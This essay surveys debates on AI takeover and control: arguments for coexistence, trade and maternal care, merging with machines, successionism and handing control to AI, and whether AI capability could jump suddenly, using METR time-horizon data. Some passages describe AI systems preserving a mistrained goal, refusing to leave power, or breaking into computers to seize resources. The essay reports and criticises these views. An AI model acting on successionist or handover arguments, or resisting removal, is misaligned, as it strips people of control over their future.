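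It can be hard to tell whether an AI system is a tool or a tool user. A chimpanzee fishing for termites is a tool user because it has a goal and chooses and handles a stick to reach it, while a hammer has no goal and does nothing unless someone swings it. Brock quotes a guide by the AI company Anthropic that describes agents as typically just language models using tools in a loop. The model proposes an action, a tool returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next action. If software counts as an object that an agent can handle, the agent is a tool user in roughly the sense biologists use for crows.

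An AI agent uses tools, but it is also a tool for whoever gave it the task, much as an apprentice carpenter uses a saw to build what someone else has ordered. So calling AI a tool doesn't settle who is in control. A more useful question is whether people could change what happens if they disagreed with it.

Imagine that a company uses an AI model to arrange business travel. At first the model lists flights and an employee buys the tickets. Later the model buys them once a manager has approved each trip. Eventually it runs the whole travel budget, negotiates with the airlines' software and starts other AI agents to help when it is busy, while the manager reads a monthly summary. The model could be the same throughout, with the company changing only what it allows the model to do and how often anyone checks. The manager can still overrule the model, but has less and less basis for doing so.

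Aguirre's proposal faces a difficulty if the same general model can be an adviser in one program and an agent in another, because a developer can't guarantee that the model will remain a tool just by selling it as one. A customer with modest programming skills could run it in a loop and give it access to a bank account. Rules would have to cover how people use models as well as how developers train them. Aguirre's proposed limits on the computing power used to run AI would help with large groups of agents, but much less with a single agent that has too much access.

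Lo and Zhao report that in September 2026 OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about the equations for moving fluids. OpenAI chose the problem and supplied the computers, so the agents were its tools. But no team of people could follow 10,000 agents step by step, so the agents must have made most of the detailed decisions themselves.

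LeCun compares this kind of arrangement to a professor directing PhD students, except that the students are supposed to become independent eventually. He expects AI to remain a tool for scientists "for a long time", and people to keep deciding what it works on. A professor can direct students without checking every calculation, but must be able to tell whether the results are any good.

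## Arguments for coexistence and for accepting succession

Some people who expect machines to surpass humans don't think this would be a disaster, either because they expect humans and machines to live together peacefully or because they believe the machines would deserve to take over. Their arguments are easier to judge if we separate three things people could lose. Control is the power to decide what happens to them and to the world. Welfare is how well their lives go. Status is their position as the most capable beings on Earth, whose work others need. A house cat, for example, has good welfare and almost no control. Alan Turing thought people would feel humbled by thinking machines even if people could still switch the machines off, in which case they would have lost only status.

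### Bees, wolves and plankton

One argument for coexistence is that parties with conflicting aims rarely destroy or subjugate each other. They usually settle into mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference, so we should expect the same of people and machines, even if the machines are misaligned.

People could wipe out honeybees but look after them for honey and pollination. In the Ethiopian highlands, grass-eating monkeys called geladas let wolves wander among their young, and the wolves hunt rodents instead of the young monkeys. Hardly anyone thinks about plankton, and although people and jellyfish sometimes injure each other, a swimmer who sees jellyfish usually swims somewhere else.

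The wolves benefit. In 2015 Vivek Venkataraman and colleagues reported that wolves caught a rodent in 67 percent of attempts when they were among geladas, and in only 25 percent when they were alone. What the geladas gain is less clear, though the wolves may keep other predators away. The monkeys can also defend themselves. When one wolf seized an infant, the adults attacked the wolf until it dropped the infant, then drove it off. Both sides of this truce can hurt each other, but people might not be able to hurt a superintelligence.

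The difference in power between people and bees is more like the one people fear between AI and humans. But people mostly look after the one bee species that makes their honey. The rusty patched bumblebee, a wild North American species, also pollinates crops, yet it has disappeared from most of its range, and the US government listed it as endangered in 2017.

A larger problem is that the argument gives every pair of species equal weight. Peaceful pairs are bound to outnumber violent ones because most species never want the same thing. People leave plankton alone mainly because they have little use for it or the water it lives in. The aurochs and the animals of cleared rainforests are better evidence of what happens when a much more powerful party wants something that a weaker one depends on. People were indifferent to most of those rainforest species too, but destroyed their habitat because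 they wanted the land or timber.

Defenders of coexistence reply that greater power doesn't make destruction more likely, since a more capable machine could also avoid people or cooperate with them more easily. Suppose a machine needs 100 units of effort to get rid of people, or 5 units a year to work around them. After 20 years, working around them will have taken as much effort as getting rid of them. If a machine ten times as capable needs 10 units or 0.5 units a year, the break-even point is still 20 years.

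The arithmetic is right, but the machine's losses from fighting people and from avoiding them probably wouldn't shrink at the same rate. Much of the loss from fighting comes from people's resistance, which matters less as the gap in power grows. Much of the loss from avoiding them is the value of the land and energy left to them, and a more capable machine might have better uses for both. But it might also find plenty of energy in space and not need ours. We can't tell from the animal examples which would happen.

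### Why people don't trade with ants

People who hope that AI will trade with us often hear the reply that we don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade with Ants*, Katja Grace (2023) argues that this reply rests on a misunderstanding of our relationship with ants. People who give it assume that ants have nothing we want, or that we could simply take it. But ants could do a lot of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, guarding crops against other insects, or carrying glue into a crack that nobody can reach.

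Ants would also be cheap to hire. A million of them eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which costs about $3 if they accept sugar. Grace guesses that they would work for $5 a day and could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean. We can't get these services by force, because killing the ants gets us only their dirt and a few crumbs.

Grace thinks the obstacle to such deals is communication. People have no way to explain a job to ants or to offer them payment for it, and an ant may not be able to remember a promise it made five minutes ago. AI systems can communicate with us, so this obstacle wouldn't prevent them from trading with us. People wouldn't need to understand everything a superintelligence thinks about, since even a message as simple as "leave the house and we won't kill you" would save people and ants a lot of trouble.

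Grace also thinks people could have less to offer machines than ants have to offer people, because ants can do many things that people can't, while machines may eventually do everything that people can. She expects people to remain useful for some niche tasks for a while, and notes that even someone with no useful skills can offer to get out of the way.

Communication makes coercion possible as well as trade. An ant that left the house to avoid being killed would be giving in to a threat. Slave owners used language to give orders to the people they enslaved. If a machine can tell people to move, it has less reason to kill them, so Grace's point is a good argument that machines would not exterminate people. It is a much weaker argument that people would keep control, or that a machine would pay them fairly for their work.

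### What trade guarantees

Economists have a stronger reason to expect trade between unequal parties, called comparative advantage. A person has a comparative advantage in a product if she gives up less than others do to make it, even if others can make it faster. Suppose that a person and an AI system can each spend an hour on either designs or food:

| | Designs per hour | Units of food per hour | Designs given up for one unit of food |
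|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| AI system | 100 | 50 | 2 |

The AI is 100 times as fast as the person at designing and 25 times as fast at producing food. But it gives up 2 designs for each unit of food it produces, while she gives up only half a design, so her comparative advantage is in food.

Suppose they trade one design for one unit of food. The person spends an hour producing 2 units of food and exchanges them for 2 designs. She could have made only 1 design herself in that hour. The AI, or its owner, gets 2 units of food for 2 designs. The AI would have needed 2.4 minutes to produce that food, and it could have made 4 designs in that time. Both sides gain at any price between 0.5 and 2 designs per unit of food. Below 0.5, the person would do better to make her own designs, and above 2, the AI would do better to produce its own food.

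This doesn't show that the person earns enough to live on. If she needs 16 units of food a day, she has to work eight hours to get them, however productive the AI becomes. Trade lets her get designs with less work, but not food. If worse soil cuts her output to 1 unit an hour, she still has a comparative advantage in food, and both sides still gain at prices between 1 and 2 designs, but she has to work 16 hours a day to eat. If her output then falls to 0.6 units an hour, both sides can still gain from trade, but she can't grow enough to live on even by working 24 hours a day.

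The example also assumes that she has land. Suppose she grows 20 units of food a day on a rented plot, and machines could use the plot for solar panels and computers to produce goods worth 30 units a day. Her landlord can charge almost 30, which is more than her whole harvest. If she owned the plot, she could rent it to the machines and eat better than before without working. Her welfare would then depend on what she owned and whether anyone could take it from her.

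Noah Smith (2026), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, thinks people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI becomes better than them at everything. He imagines an amount of computing power that could do either $1,000 worth of a doctor's work or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering in an hour, while a human doctor produces only $200 worth. Using the AI as a doctor would produce $1,000 less than using it as an engineer, so it makes sense for the AI to do the engineering and the human to see the patients. More computing power wouldn't necessarily change this, because a richer society would find more valuable uses for AI.

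Smith's argument depends on AI being limited by something that people don't need, such as computer chips. If the limit is energy or land, the owners of AI could bid up the price until other people couldn't afford food. Smith compares this with horses, which were replaced partly because people had better uses for urban land and for the time spent looking after them. When he republished the essay two years later, he stressed this condition and called for laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the energy and land that people need.

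Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, expects shared resources to become the limit eventually. He uses a standard model in which output depends on technology, labour, capital and land:

output = A × L<sup>a</sup> × K<sup>b</sup> × W<sup>c</sup>

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of labour (human or AI), K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker.

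With illustrative exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, wages fall by about 94 percent if AI multiplies the labour supply by 1,000 and nothing else changes. If machines also build 1,000 times as much capital, wages fall by only half, entirely because the supply of land is fixed. Technology would have to become twice as productive to offset this.

Barnett thinks this could well happen for many years, and wages might even rise. But he doesn't think technology can improve forever. Productivity growth of just 1 percent a year would multiply output by about 10<sup>129</sup> over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding more AI workers would push wages down. In an economy of humans, wages can't stay below what a person needs to survive, because workers would die and labour would become scarce. An AI worker might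 need much less energy than a person, so wages could stay below that level.

In January 2025 Barnett put the chance of human wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He doesn't predict that people will starve, since they could live on dividends, government payments or charity. Smith likewise expects most governments to step in before people starve. But both views depend on people keeping enough control to defend their property or tax the machines' owners. Comparative advantage can't provide that control, because the theory is based on the assumption that each side trades voluntarily and keeps what it owns.

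### What care would consist of

People with nothing left to trade might still do well if the machines cared about them. In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, proposed that developers give AI something like maternal instincts. He doubted that people could keep much cleverer machines submissive, and the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to build such instincts. Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

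He hopes the machines would keep these instincts as they improved themselves. A mother who loves her child wouldn't take a pill that made her stop loving the child, because she would expect the child to suffer. This seems right if the machines really care about people. But if training gave them a slightly different goal, such as making people look contented, they would have the same reason to preserve that goal.

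The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh, writing in Arab News, suggests that kindness might come with high intelligence. He says the most intelligent people he meets are often among the kindest, and thinks a superintelligence might see that cruelty and domination are inefficient. But intelligent people can also feel sympathy, which a machine might not. If LeCun is right that intelligence doesn't produce a wish to dominate, we shouldn't expect it to produce kindness either.

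Even a machine that wanted to help would have to decide what counted as help. Vincent Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, tests this by imagining humans who devote themselves to ants. He writes seven short memoirs by such humans, each of whom follows different rules:

| What the humans do | What happens to the ants |
|---|---|
| Build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters, but study nothing | A disease destroys colonies, and nobody investigates it |
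| Maximise their satisfaction from killing anteaters near colonies | The humans breed anteaters so that they have more to kill |
| Study the world in their free time, but help only in the old ways | The humans identify a deadly fungus, and the colonies still collapse |
| Give the ants information and never intervene | The ants learn where food is but can't understand infection |
| Act on their own theories, but only in ways that ants can recognise | The humans lead infected ants away but may not use an antifungal, so many colonies die |
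| Do anything except change what the ants hold sacred, such as the anthill | The humans settle other planets to protect the ants, which have to stay on Earth |
| Do what they think the ants would want if they understood more | A council of humans argues about it and sends some ants off at close to the speed of light |

Under tight rules the humans can't stop the fungus, but under loose rules they can do things that the ants can't judge, including breeding anteaters. Conitzer finds no version completely satisfactory. He suspects that many people who work on alignment are imagining AI much closer to human level than humans are to ants.

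Unlike his ants, a patient can accept an antifungal without understanding the chemistry, because she knows what medicine is, can ask questions and can see whether other patients recover. Grace's point about communication applies here too, since people could discuss many of a machine's plans with it. They would be in the ants' position only with plans they lacked the concepts to discuss, though a superintelligence might have many of those.

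Conitzer defines alignment as doing what the weaker party would want by its own concepts. Mothers often depart from this, as when they have a baby vaccinated although it objects or choose where the family lives. A baby can get its mother out of bed at night, but it has no say in most decisions that shape its life. Most babies grow up and make their own decisions, whereas people might never catch up with the machines. Hinton's proposal could therefore protect human welfare for as long as the machines cared, but people would have little control. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who spoke at the same conference, objected to the proposal and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

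### Merging with machines

Another proposal is to stop humans and machines from being separate sides. In 2015 Sam Altman called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, a warning that the newsletter Platformer revisited in 2026. His case for merging appeared in a 2017 essay called "The Merge", in which he used the comparison with a rival species to argue that people and machines should form one team. Otherwise humans might turn out to be a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. (A bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer and then hands over to the main software.)

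Altman thought a merger could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot. He thought it had already begun, because phones and social media were influencing what people did and felt. Elon Musk also wants to connect brains with computers. According to an Axios report quoted in *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Musk expects superintelligence to make people "like pet Labradors" but has backed technology that amplifies the brain to keep people ahead.

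A merger preserves human control only if the human part still influences what the combined system does. Chess is a discouraging precedent. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament against teams that included grandmasters, because they were good at deciding when to trust which program. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner usually has little to add. If merged people competed, those who left more decisions to the machine part might win more often, until the human part had little influence. People who couldn't afford to merge, or didn't want to, would still be a separate and weaker group.

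Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, thinks people and machines already depend on each other so much that it is misleading to picture them as two rival species. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?*, he describes AI as a major evolutionary transition, a term the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry used for events such as the origin of complex cells and insect colonies. In such a transition, things that once reproduced independently join into a larger whole and can then reproduce only as part of it. They divide up the work, and new ways of storing and passing on information appear.

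Agüera y Arcas applies the idea to modern society. Most New Yorkers would die without farms, power stations and lorries, whereas the Pirahã, a people of the Amazon, can walk into the jungle with no tools and return three days later with baskets of food. He treats the industrial revolution as a partnership between people and engines, in which coal and machines supported a much larger human population. He argues that AI continues this history, because a model distils what many people have written and is in that sense human intelligence.

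This account gives people some reason for hope, because earlier transitions didn't wipe out the older forms of life. Bacteria that stayed independent still thrive more than a billion years after others became part of complex cells. Those that joined became mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy. They are extremely numerous, but most of the genes for building them are now in the cell's nucleus, so they can't live or reproduce alone. A similar future for people might be comfortable, but they would not be in control.

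Agüera y Arcas himself warns that "dependency is vulnerability". A nuclear explosion in space could destroy most electronics across the United States with an electromagnetic pulse. The Pirahã wouldn't notice, but he expects mass death in any country that suddenly lost its electronics. AI systems currently depend on people too, to make their chips and run their power stations. If machines took over that work, only people would depend on the partnership.

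### Machines as humanity's children

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed the prospect of machines replacing us. In *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), he described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, because we would build them and pass on our knowledge and values to them. He thought we should give the machines every advantage and step aside when we had nothing left to contribute.

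Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on training machines through reward, defended a similar view in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession". In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession is inevitable. He said that humanity has no single government or shared view that could stop it, and that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level. He also said that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Sutton therefore expects AI or enhanced humans to succeed people as they are now, and thinks people could choose to be proud of this.

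Sutton accepts the view, which LeCun rejects, that greater intelligence leads to control. He therefore agrees with people who fear AI about much of what will happen, but not about whether it would be bad. His claim that succession is inevitable doesn't settle that, since inevitable events can be terrible. The claim is also doubtful, because countries have agreed to give up a technology without having a common government. In 1987 they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although AI is far more profitable than those chemicals and harder to replace.

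The comparison with children leaves out some of the reasons parents are content to be outlived. Parents usually hope their children will be happy, and nobody knows whether machines can be happy or feel anything at all. If they can't feel anything, replacing people with machines would leave a world with great achievements and nobody to enjoy them. Parents also don't expect their children to kill them. If machines' lives were as valuable as ours, that would be a reason to make room for them, but making room needn't require people to disappear.

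In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that some people in San Francisco still hold views like Moravec's. She cites an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis, who calls humans an intermediate step and suggests that creating our successors may be our purpose. Musk first became interested in AI partly to oppose the successionism of Google co-founder Larry Page. Teslo thinks he has now accepted the possibility of succession, since he has described superintelligence spreading to the stars as a success for a "biological bootloader".

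Someone may reasonably decide to make sacrifices for a successor, but that doesn't entitle them to sacrifice everyone else. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* accuses AI executives of pursuing a post-human future without the consent of the people it would affect. This objection applies even if Moravec was right about how valuable the machines would be.

### Handing over control but not welfare

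In *Against Against Handover*, Alexander (2026) distinguishes successionism from what he calls handoverism. Successionists would let AI systems kill people or override their interests. Handoverists want human interests to come first but think that aligned AI systems in positions of power might serve those interests best. People would then lose control and status but might have better lives.

Scott Alexander compares government to rubbish collection. If robots collected rubbish better than people did, we would let them do it, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently. He thinks people who want humans in charge for its own sake make the same mistake as nationalists who insist on a ruler from their own ethnic group. This is a good argument that status matters less than people think. It is less convincing about control, because people can replace a rubbish collector when the service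 gets worse, but might not be able to replace an AI government.

His case is strongest where the alternative is control by a few people. Would-be dictators now depend on soldiers and workers, who can refuse to obey. If AI systems replaced those soldiers and workers, whoever commanded the machines could seize power and keep it. Alexander proposes building AI soldiers that are loyal to democracy rather than to any person. That would let machines determine whether a government survived, but human soldiers already have that power.

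He also imagines a perfectly honest AI running for president, and AI delegates that vote as each citizen would after studying the issues for thousands of hours. Citizens could overrule their delegates, so they would keep a good deal of control, at least while they understood enough to use it. His most extreme version includes no way to overrule the AI. Teslo quotes him as saying that he would rather let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction, provided people were satisfied that it was fully aligned.

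Teslo asks how anyone could establish that, what democracy would then mean, and when most of humanity would have agreed to it. She also worries about how people would remain useful to one another. That problem could remain even if a benevolent AI met every material need, which is a reason not to dismiss status as vanity.

Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, contrasts this figure with handover's extreme unpopularity among the public. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has denied that he or his company favours handover. Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements, but Williams thinks that Amodei's writing, and more explicit remarks by other Anthropic leaders, suggest otherwise.

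Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, rejected the idea in a post on X on 22 November 2026, two days after an Anthropic mathematician announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude model. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as writing, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." He wants technology that gives all humans more agency, and he criticised the "lazy" view that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only task is to make it safe.

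In the same post, Wang wrote that it is hard to imagine people controlling AI that improves itself without constraints, or a superintelligence 1,000 times as capable as they are in every field. If he is right, his two positions are compatible only if companies don't build such systems. He didn't call for that, but he did call for the whole industry to leave its "default path". The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* points out that he didn't say whether Meta was on that path. In a follow-up post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he mentioned Mark Zuckerberg's call for every lab to use most of its computing power to serve customers rather than to make AI improve itself. That might slow development, but it wouldn't settle who is in control once superintelligence exists.

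Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies know that people don't want a handover but have no better plan for living with superintelligence. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, proposes using AI monitoring and keeping well-aligned systems ahead of dangerous ones. Mowshowitz says this would require a cap on the speed of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce. Mowshowitz thinks every alternative to handover is worse, except not building superintelligent AI.

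Temporarily handing power to an AI is a possible compromise, but people might be unable to take the power back. They could elect Alexander's AI president for four years, planning to vote it out if they were unhappy. A human president who loses an election leaves partly because soldiers and officials would stop obeying, but an AI president might have AI soldiers and officials. If those systems would not remove it, people would have to rely on its willingness to leave, and they would learn whether they had judged that correctly only after giving it power.

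## Whether the gap between humans and chimpanzees predicts a sudden AI lead

The faster AI pulls ahead of people, the less chance they have to notice that they are losing control and respond. If the change takes decades, each new AI system is only a little more capable than systems people already know, so engineers have time to fix faults, legislatures to pass laws, and a bank that has handed too many decisions to software to retrain its staff. If the change takes months, the first serious failure might come from a system that people can no longer correct.

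Suppose a company needs six months to check a new model properly. If it builds one model a year, it finishes checking each one before the next is ready. If it builds one every three months, it will have built two more by the time it finds a fault in the first, perhaps with the faulty model's help. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the rate of acceleration determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges it doesn't yet know how to automate AI research fully and keep the results aligned.

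### A modest change to an ape brain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to work on the dangers of superintelligence, expects AI to pull ahead abruptly. He argued for this in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson and in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), partly by comparing humans with chimpanzees.

The human and chimpanzee lineages split recently by evolutionary standards. A human brain is only three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same structure. Natural selection works through small, unplanned changes, so it probably didn't redesign the ape brain from scratch. Yet humans have walked on the Moon, while chimpanzees depend for their survival on people leaving them some forest. A modest change in the brain seems to have produced an enormous difference in power.

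AI developers can make changes at least as large in a year or two, for example by training a model with four times as much computing power. If ability depends on design in machines as it seems to in apes, one such change might turn a system of limited use into one far more capable than people. Yudkowsky also expects a sufficiently capable AI to improve its own design, which no ape could do. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes the human precedent as the evidence people usually give for expecting a discontinuity in AI progress.

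Humans became dominant long after their brains reached their present size, which complicates this argument. Humans 100,000 years ago still foraged for food, as chimpanzees did, though they had fire and spears. Yudkowsky could still be right that a modest change made human dominance possible. But that dominance took a very long time to appear, and we can't infer from this precedent how long similar results would take in machines that can copy what they know in seconds.

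### What natural selection rewarded

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, gave the best-known reply in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". He argues that natural selection was not favouring chimpanzees that were good at technology, science or building up culture. A chimpanzee did well by finding food, avoiding leopards and getting along with its group. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls this the changing selection pressures argument.

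If Christiano is right, simple changes could have made chimpanzees much better at technology, but those changes wouldn't have spread because they helped each individual too little. Natural selection doesn't favor skills for being valuable many generations later. It also acts mainly on individuals, while much of the benefit of human intelligence goes to the group. Once our ancestors' way of life began to reward these abilities, many easy improvements were available at once, and human abilities grew quickly.

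Developers, by contrast, try to make AI useful at every stage. If a simple change would make a programming assistant ten times as useful, some company will probably make that change as soon as it can, because its competitors are looking for it too. The first AI system able to transform the economy should therefore follow slightly worse systems that had already begun to transform it. An AI partway to human ability would also be worth much more to an employer than a chimpanzee, because developers would have trained it to do useful work.

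Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, even though he expects AI to have larger effects earlier than Yudkowsky does, because the weaker systems already speed things up. He defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, several times the usual rate. He doesn't find gradual progress especially safe either. According to Forbes Australia, he told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

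Christiano's argument depends on developers finding simple, powerful changes soon after they become possible, but developers can miss such changes too. They can most easily train abilities that a computer can check, such as writing code that passes a test. It is much harder to score how well an AI judges which research questions are worth pursuing. If AI mainly lacked an ability like that, a simple change that supplied it could still cause a jump in capability.

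The archaeological record also raises a difficulty, because selection probably favoured hominins whose hands suited stone tools, which means it did act on the use of technology. Christiano could reasonably answer that those tools hardly changed for very long periods, and that skill at using a fixed toolkit is different from skill at improving one. Companies do pay for improvement. His argument makes a large jump less likely, but it can't rule out one from an ability that nobody thought to measure.

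### The one-time gain from culture

Some of Yudkowsky's colleagues predict a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while the methods that kept it aligned stop working. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that the human leap had a specific cause that AI development doesn't share.

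In Pope's explanation, an animal learns throughout its life, but nearly all of that knowledge disappears when it dies, and only its genes reach the next generation. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.26 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one adjustment to the species. Human culture let people pass on some of what they had learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, that would equal about 126,000 adjustments per generation. Pope concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

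In his view, humans took off because they stopped losing this learning, a change that didn't require their brains to improve suddenly. AI developers never waste learning on that scale. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, which learns from what people have written. That model already has the gain that culture gave humans, so it can't get the same gain again.

Developers often train a new model from scratch, which throws away some earlier work. But if each model uses ten times as much computing power as the one before, all the earlier models together used only about 11 percent as much as the newest, so recovering everything they had learned would add little. Pope also points out that OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power, which would be difficult if larger models usually brought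 sudden leaps.

Quintin Pope compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers have no reason to expect explosions, since they don't use landmines. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard is too strict, because hardly any precedents would be left if we dismissed every one that could be explained by a mechanism AI doesn't share. The objection is partly right, but a good explanation of a precedent should still change how much weight we give it.

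A more serious problem is that Pope's account of other animals is too simple. They also learn from one another, so passing on knowledge wasn't enough for a takeoff. Humans must have had something more, perhaps the ability to keep finding new kinds of improvement. AI systems could learn from human culture and still lack whatever that was. An agent may also work on a problem for hours and lose what it learned when the job ends, unless developers save it or train a later model on it. If AI systems became good at building on one another's discoveries, they might make a second large gain beyond what they got from human writing.

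Pope accepts that AI could still take off fast. AI systems might contribute to AI research, and progress might accelerate sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. They might also collect their own data, for instance by running biology experiments faster than human scientists can. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human transition, easier to test along the way, and limited to areas where AI has new data to learn from.

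### The economy behind every new tool

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that human power comes from a huge collection of tools, specialists and institutions, and that people have always used their newest tools to make the next ones. He therefore rejects the idea of a single mind pulling ahead by thinking better. He borrows the example of Intel from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel uses computers to design better chips, which make those computers faster, yet its growth slowed as the company got larger.

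Vinding doubts that a shortage of programmers is the main obstacle to better machines. Even if a million times as many agents began writing software tomorrow, progress would soon depend on how fast people could build chip factories and power stations, however intelligent the agents were. Many machines already reach 15 to 40 percent of the efficiency that physics allows, so engineers could double their efficiency only once or twice. He also observes that computing power grew exponentially for decades while economic growth stayed fairly steady or declined slightly.

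The Intel example has a weakness, because people still did much of the work. Suppose computers do half the work of designing a chip. Making them ten times as fast cuts the total time to only 55 percent of what it was, since the human half takes as long as before. If computers do 95 percent of the work, the same speedup cuts the total to 14.5 percent, which makes the design almost seven times as fast. Self-improvement in companies may therefore have been slow because people did part of the work, and AI might remove that limit.

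AI systems might also gain power without making the whole economy grow faster. A system that broke into other people's computers could use existing power stations and factories. Vinding is probably right that hardware and energy would limit how fast the economy grows, but those limits would not prevent AI from taking control of a larger share of what people have already built.

### Time horizons

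METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, produces the most widely cited measure of how fast AI is improving. It pays skilled people to complete tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It gives the same tasks to an AI agent and estimates how the agent's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which METR expects the agent to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a person needs, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

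The first four figures in the table come from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last is based on a new set of harder tasks and comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

| Date | Model | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| December 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
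| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models | up to 27 hours |

Individual figures can be very uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of METR's hardest tasks. The overall trend is clearer. METR once estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, slightly more than tripling each year. Kinniment and colleagues now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons* attributed the faster growth to spending on reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results during training, and expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. It hadn't slowed by November 2026.

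At this pace, a thousandfold increase takes about three years. The kind of leap Yudkowsky infers from apes would look more like a thousandfold increase from one model to the next, and no such leap has appeared. However, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that growth had sped up on three of its four measures, and that two straight trends with a bend between them fitted the data best. The bend seems to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

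Real work is harder than METR's tasks, which come with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents' success rate doubled from 23 to 46 percent between March and October 2026 on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That is a rapid gain, but the latest rate puts their 50 percent horizon at around three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's highest figure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam, who supplied Vinding's Intel example, argues from such data that the standard charts exaggerate what AI can do by a large and growing margin.

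### Progress inside AI companies

METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. In a report published on 5 November 2026, it estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that a combined index of benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in Anthropic's training computing power. Its best guess is that about 80 percent of the speed-up comes from AI helping with the research, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

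The philosopher Toby Ord suggests instead that the scores may reflect a one-off jump, because Anthropic trained its Mythos model on a much larger scale than earlier ones. Allowing for that, he finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models' scores could be read as a single jump, but thinks the scores of unreleased models show that the trend has become steeper. Anthropic redacted most of the other evidence that METR found most convincing, so outsiders can't check how strong it is.

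In October 2026, Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index had risen steadily, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed one model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International.

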